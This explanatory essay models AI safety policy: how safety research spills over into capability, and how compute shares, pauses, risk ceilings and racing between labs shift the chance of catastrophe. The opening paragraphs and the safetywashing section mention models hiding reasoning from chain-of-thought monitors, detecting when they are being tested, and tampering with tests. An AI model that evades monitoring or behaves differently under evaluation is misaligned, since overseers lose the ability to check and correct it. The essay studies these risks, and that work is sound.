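S is no easier to measure than D. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the text that a model writes while working through a problem. He expects the main existing methods of checking alignment to get worse as models improve. Kaplan accepts that a stronger model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought when asked to. If monitoring does get worse as models improve, the same knowledge will protect researchers less, and a level of safety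 that developers reach once may not be enough at the next step.

Kaplan suggests making monitoring models more capable in proportion to the growth of the models they watch, which could help to catch specific misconduct such as tampering with tests. This is a ratio target, which suits a problem that continues. Anthropic's larger recent models score better than its smaller ones on its automated tests for misaligned behaviour, which is some evidence that the problem may not continue. But Kaplan treats these scores with caution because the models are also getting better at detecting when they are being tested.

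Joint production creates another difficulty for capability limits. A developer who reaches a limit before the safety milestone has to add the remaining safety without adding capability. Suppose the developer has S = 30 and D = 100, the limit is D = 110, and the milestone is S = 50. Research with a yield ratio of 2 reaches the milestone exactly at the limit. Research with a yield ratio of 1 reaches only S = 40 at the limit, and the remaining 10 units have to come from work that doesn't increase D.

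The limit is less restrictive if it applies to the models developers train and not to what they know. Developers could then continue interpretability research that also taught them how to build stronger models, as long as they didn't build them. But the unused knowledge would accumulate, so the first model trained after the limit was lifted might be far more capable than the previous one. The safety requirement would have to allow for a jump of that size. If researchers can reach the milestone only by studying models beyond the limit, they have to either stay within it permanently or exceed it before they are prepared.

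## Frontier AI: how large the spillover is and what it changes

A limit on capability is easiest to keep if developers can finish the safety research without building stronger models. AI researchers disagree about whether that is possible and about the size of the spillover, the part of work meant for safety that also advances capability.

### Does safety research need stronger models?

Many people at AI companies think that more capable AI helps safety research. Altman wrote that safety and capabilities often have to advance together, and the researcher who defended the early work on RLHF expected most effective safety work to happen on systems much closer to being dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites a related argument by Dario Amodei, who thinks safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could with earlier ones.

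Other researchers think the hardest problems are conceptual. In their view, stronger AI wouldn't help with any of the four problems in the toy model, which take 25 years each, and building it would only leave less time to solve them.

How much safety research depends on newer models probably varies by method. Nobody could study chain-of-thought monitoring until models wrote out their reasoning, but a proof that some kind of goal is safe to give to any agent, if anyone had one, would not depend on which model was newest. What matters is which methods are the bottleneck for safety.

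In a growth model, the disagreement is about two parameters: how much more researchers learn from a month of safety work when AI models are stronger, and how much of what they learn on weak models still works on strong ones.

### Safety scores that follow capability

Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety tests track general ability. They gave many language models a set of ordinary capability tests and used a standard statistical method to reduce each model's results to one capability score. They then compared these scores with the models' results on each safety test.

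Scores on some safety tests, including tests of whether a model knows what people consider wrong and a popular test of truthfulness, closely followed general capability, but scores on tests of bias and of telling users what they want to hear did not. More capable models were more dangerous by one measure, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Ren and colleagues warned that a company could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, which their title calls "safetywashing".

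If scores on a safety test correlate closely with capability, the test may measure little except capability, or more capable models may really be safer in that respect. Kaplan reported in 2026 that Anthropic's larger models do better on tests for misaligned behaviour, but this result is similarly ambiguous because larger models are also better at detecting when they are being tested.

The correlations also don't measure spillover, the effect of safety research on capability. They describe how safety scores change when models improve in general, and two models' test scores can't be used to tell whether safety research made one of them more capable.

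Even the amount of effort going into safety is uncertain. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026, but Gan notes that the figure relies on best-effort labels. The company plans its computing power as a single pool and doesn't assess it by individual workload.

Automation could raise or lower the yield ratio. AI systems can improve a method quickly if they can immediately measure whether an idea worked. Capability research has many such measures, but there is no trusted measure of whether a model would betray its developers if it had the chance. This suggests that automation will speed up capability research more than safety research. Amodei's argument supports the opposite conclusion but gives no estimate of the effect's size, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats it as a reason for optimism rather than a number that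 a regulator could rely on.

### The case of interpretability

Interpretability is the most disputed example of spillover. Researchers at Anthropic found that language models contain "induction heads", components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used a small task based on this finding to test designs for a faster kind of language model. Existing designs did badly on the task, but their new design did well.

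So a discovery about how models work helped someone build a different model, though it is harder to say how much it helped. The designers might have reached the same design anyway, because a second task they used, recalling which value went with which key, exposed a similar weakness without any help from induction heads. Much of the progress in AI has also come from larger models and from trial and error, neither of which requires understanding what a network is computing. But if interpretability research gets better at explaining why models fail, it should also get better at suggesting how to improve them.

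### A laboratory with three uses for its computing power

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built the most detailed of these models of a frontier laboratory. The laboratory devotes a share x of its computing power, K, to capability research, a share s to safety research, and the rest to customers. At full speed the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, and K doubles every six months.

Capability, which Gan writes as F, takes the place of the hazard stock D. It runs from 0, when AI can automate software engineering, to 1, when AI surpasses top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. It grows according to

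dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^0.5

so four times as much computing power makes research twice as fast. The factor φ(F) rises tenfold along the way, because stronger models are better at helping with research. At full speed the whole process takes 18 months, and the second half of it takes only the last three. If the laboratory halves its research share, it finishes after about 22 months. The delay is only four months because K keeps growing.

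Safety knowledge grows according to

dS/dt = 0.086 · [0.5 + 0.5 · (s/0.05)^0.5]

The first 0.5 represents learning that needs no dedicated computing power, such as studying models already in use. The rest has diminishing returns to computing power. Doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth, and giving safety all the computing power makes learning 2.7 times as fast as at 5%.

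The hazard rate has the same form as in the rule for single projects, with F in place of D:

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt] · e^(−S)

State risk and step risk each account for half of the hazard at full speed. Gan sets their size so that the cumulative hazard over the 18 months is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.

The 75% is an assumption and not an estimate. It comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 0.086 comes from the same example, which supposes that strict regulation would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40%, or a cumulative risk of 0.511. Gan treats this regulation as a 12-month pause at the start. The pause itself adds 0.018, so a year of safety research has to cut the remaining 1.386 to 0.493, and

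1.386 · e^(−12 × 0.086) ≈ 0.493

In other words, the productivity of safety research is a number worked out backwards from two judgments about risk.

Gan then asks how far a regulator could lower the chance of catastrophe if customers could lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. Raising the safety share to 14.8% for the whole period, by reducing services to customers, lowers the chance to 58%. Doing more of the safety work early lowers it to 51% with the same total loss of services, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later, and customers give up less while the models are still weak.

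The regulator could also take the computing power from capability research. Each percentage point moved from there to safety delays the end of capability research by about 0.11 months and removes 25% more risk than a point taken from customers. But the delay also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that becomes available when the research ends. Customers are the better source if they can use more than about 64% of all computing power after that. Otherwise the regulator should take some from capability research too.

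### When safety research also advances capability

The calculations so far assume no spillover. To add it, Gan multiplies the full-speed pace of capability research by

[(x + 0.2s) / (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05)]^0.5

A unit of computing power used for safety research now advances capability as much as 0.2 units used for capability research, though nobody has measured this figure. The denominator keeps the full-speed path at 18 months.

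If the regulator sets the safety share at 14.5% and leaves research at 50%, the fraction is 0.529/0.51. Capability then advances about 1.8% faster, and the laboratory finishes about six days sooner. The extra speed raises the chance of catastrophe by less than a percentage point.

| Chance of catastrophe | No spillover | Spillover of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed, 5% safety | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 14.5% safety, chosen in advance | 58.1% | 58.7% |
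| Best affordable shares, chosen once the spillover is known | 58.1% | 53.2% |

Gan's figures imply that an extra percentage point of safety research lowers cumulative risk by about 0.033, while the faster progress it causes adds back only about 0.0016, or 5% of the reduction. Even if safety research advanced capability as much as capability research does, the spillover would offset less than a quarter of the reduction. The offset is small because capability research already has such a large share that a little more barely speeds up progress. This safety research easily passes the break-even rule for single projects.

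That reasoning fits spillover that rises with computing power much better than it fits a discovery that speeds up everyone's research. Gan calculates in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) that, at full speed, each month of delay lowers cumulative risk by about 0.083. Suppose an interpretability finding made all capability research 10% faster. The laboratory would finish about a month sooner, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75% to about 77%. To offset this, the finding would have to cut every later hazard by about 6%. If it made capability research 20% faster, it would have to cut them by about 11%.

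### Why it is costly to commit early

In the last row of the table, an informed regulator gets a safer result with spillover than without it, because of the cost to customers. This is surprising, since spillover ought to make things worse.

With spillover, the laboratory finishes slightly earlier, so customers get better models and more computing power sooner. At Gan's prices, finishing six days earlier saves about 1.2 units of service out of a budget of 3.6. A regulator who thought the whole budget was spent would still have a third of it left, enough to raise the safety share by about four more percentage points. This accounts for most of the fall from 58.7% to 53.2%.

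But the regulator must choose the shares before knowing whether there is any spillover, and stay within the budget either way. The safe choice is to plan for no spillover and forgo some safety research if that turns out to be wrong. Gan calls the difference between the chosen rule and the best rule the regulator could have chosen with that knowledge "regret".

Gan tests this with 13 versions of safety research. Some make it less productive, some make its results fade as models get stronger, and some extend the danger beyond the 18 months. In the ten versions without spillover, a rule fixed in advance is never more than 0.28 percentage points worse than the best informed rule. Without spillover, the productivity of safety research doesn't affect when capability arrives or what customers lose. The regulator therefore knows which rules are affordable, and the best affordable rule is nearly the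 same in all ten versions.

At the 11.5% budget, the largest regret is 5.9 percentage points, which occurs when safety research has spillover and also benefits from the growth in total computing power. Finding out whether there is spillover would remove this regret, but finding out whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. With six times the budget, the largest regret rises to 7.8 points.

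The productivity of safety research matters little for choosing between these rules, but it greatly affects how dangerous the result is. The next table shows the results of applying the same rule, with 50% research and 14.5% safety, to several versions of Gan's model.

| Assumption about safety research | Full speed | 14.5% safety |
|---|---|---|
| As in the main scenario | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| Half as productive | 93.5% | 88.4% |
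| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Half of early knowledge stops working by the end | 87.4% | 77.1% |
| Also benefits from growth in total computing power | 59.2% | 35.2% |
| As in the main scenario, but the danger continues afterwards | 99.98% | 99.3% |

The last row shows how much depends on the assumption that the danger ends when AI reaches the final level. The row above it concerns automation. In the main scenario, capability research becomes 28 times as fast in 18 months, while safety research stays at the same pace for a given share of the computing power. If more computing power speeds up safety research too, the risk at full speed is 16 percentage points lower.

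### Limits that spillover weakens

Spillover weakens policies more when they work by slowing the laboratory down. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* compares several such policies, each set to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months. The figures are percentage-point changes in the chance of catastrophe, which starts at 75% in every column.

| Policy | Main scenario | Spillover of 0.2 | Safety research a quarter as productive | Safety research becomes three times as productive |
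|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | −58.6 | −58.6 | −15.3 | −63.2 |
| Pause, with research computing power moved to safety | −54.8 | −48.7 | −20.8 | −55.3 |
| More safety at customers' expense, no slowdown | −29.1 | −27.7 | −7.4 | −35.9 |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | −10.5 | +23.9 | +24.5 | −65.0 |
| Research must use older models | −6.8 | −6.8 | +12.1 | −18.9 |

The ceiling on monthly risk works badly with spillover. Under this policy, the laboratory slows down whenever the hazard rate would exceed the limit and moves the freed computing power into safety research, but that research also advances capability. If the laboratory stops all capability research and puts the full 55% into safety, capability still advances at 46% of the full pace. To go any slower, it has to cut safety research too. At a tenth of the full pace, safety research can have only about 2.6%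 of the computing power, half its usual share. The laboratory then spends many months with a dangerous system while slowly learning how to control it.

Minimum shares avoid this problem because the regulator can adjust for it. In the main scenario, this policy leaves 7.7% of computing power for capability research. With spillover, the regulator can cut that to about 2.9% and get the same pace with the same amount of safety research.

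This ceiling follows a fixed procedure, and a better procedure might improve on it. The assumption of 0.2 is also quite strong when safety gets a very large share, because it implies that a laboratory that put all its computing power into safety would reach the final level in about 24 months, only six months later than at full speed. If most spillover comes from a few kinds of safety work, a laboratory could avoid those kinds and slow down much more.

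### When slowing down adds risk

A pause involves the same trade-off as the rule for single projects, between a month of safety research and a month of state risk. If the laboratory afterwards follows the same path as before, an extra month of waiting lowers cumulative risk when

safety knowledge gained in the month × cumulative risk still ahead > state hazard during the month

At the start of the 18 months, the left-hand side is 0.086 × 1.386, or about 0.119, and the right-hand side is about 0.002, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. Waiting starts to add risk at month 15.9, because by then the current system is dangerous and less of the risk lies ahead. That change comes at month 16.7 if the laboratory moves its capability computing power into safety during the pause, and at month 14.8 if it sends everything to customers.

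When safety research produces no knowledge, the left-hand side is zero. Limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power then raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring researchers to use older models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the resulting delay comes near the end, when state risk is highest.

A pause can still help in that case because computing power keeps growing while the laboratory waits, which lets the laboratory move through the most dangerous levels faster afterward. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything from it, but a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises that chance. If moving faster makes each step riskier, the pause could easily be harmful.

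Useless safety research is an extreme case. Gan finds that a permanently lower research share starts to add risk when safety research is less than about 16% as productive as in the main scenario. This excludes any benefit from giving the computing power to safety.

Whether the ceiling helps when safety research is less productive depends on what is held fixed. One can keep the underlying dangers the same, so that the full-speed risk rises above 75%, or assume smaller dangers, so that it stays at 75%. The table of policies uses the second approach, and with safety research half as productive, the ceiling raises risk. With the same drop in productivity but unchanged dangers, full speed carries a 93.5% chance of catastrophe and the ceiling lowers it to 88.1%, because more risk lies ahead and each month of learning protects against more.

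Slowing down can also be a mistake when a foreign rival keeps racing. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the rival starts six months behind, and a ceiling on monthly risk or a rule about older models lowers the leading country's own risk but raises global risk. Both policies delay the leader mainly near the end, when the rival can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability.

### What competition does to the answer

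In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three laboratories race for commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning, and each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds. Gan sets the strength of the competition so that each chooses to put 50% of its computing power into capability research. Under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would put in 0.06%, take 69 months and face a 6% chance of catastrophe.

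In this model, state risk accounts for half of the hazard at full speed. If it accounted for more than about 79%, no strength of competition would make three laboratories settle at 50% research, because each would rather go much slower or as fast as it could. That threshold doesn't mark where slowing down starts to add risk. Gan's fitted values imply that a month of delay lowers cumulative risk by about 0.094 when state risk is a quarter of the hazard, and still by about 0.072 when it is three-quarters.

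Racing also offsets some of the benefit of better safety research. If safety research became 25% more productive and no laboratory changed speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. The same risk compensation occurs in Trammell's model, but here it is only partial. The laboratories also speed up if each is forced to put 25% of its computing power into safety. They raise their research share to 75%, which leaves no computing power for customers, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54%.

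The starting probability matters more in the racing model than in the single-laboratory model. In the single-laboratory model, the best policy paid for by customers removes about half of the cumulative risk whatever the starting probability, lowering a 75% chance to 51%, a 25% chance to 14% and a 5% chance to 2.6%. Someone who starts at 5%, near the middle of surveys of AI researchers, can therefore accept Gan's ranking of policies and still think the policies achieve far less. In the racing model, if the starting probability is below about 12%, the risk is so low that the laboratories would go faster than 50% even without a prize for arriving first.

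### Learning early or learning late

The model can also show how much the results depend on whether safety research needs stronger AI models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* looks for the best time to start a 12-month pause in which computing power moves from capability research to safety research. This comparison has no spillover, and the full-speed risk is 75% in each row.

| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
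|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times the start | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting for stronger models isn't worthwhile if they only make safety research more productive, at least up to a factor of three. Waiting has a clear advantage only if early knowledge also fades, and even then it lowers the risk by about three percentage points. How well early results carry over to later systems matters more than when the pause happens, because losing half of those results roughly doubles the remaining risk. The answer would be different if almost nothing useful could be learned from early models, since that would be a much larger difference in productivity than a factor of three.

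The case for learning first also matters if a regulator promises both a ceiling on monthly risk and a maximum delay of 12 months, which is a level target with a deadline. In the main scenario, the final system's state risk before any safety knowledge is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to cut it by that factor. This takes 4.05 units of knowledge, since e^4.05 is about 57. With all its computing power in safety research, the laboratory would need at least 17.2 months to learn this much. It has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of delay.

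No policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes. If it is at least 69% as productive, one known policy can. Under that policy, the laboratory works only on safety for the first year, then repeats the full-speed path. Its total computing power has grown so much by then that it uses only an eighth of it for capability. Customers get nothing until month 30.

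The proof that this works assumes no spillover. With a spillover of 0.2, a year spent only on safety would also make the laboratory's models stronger. If the laboratory put everything into safety from the start, it would reach the final level after about 24 months with around 5.6 units of safety knowledge. That is more than the final state risk requires, so the regulator might still keep both promises if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. But the laboratory would have to learn while the danger was growing, with less time to discover that its safety research was weaker than it thought.
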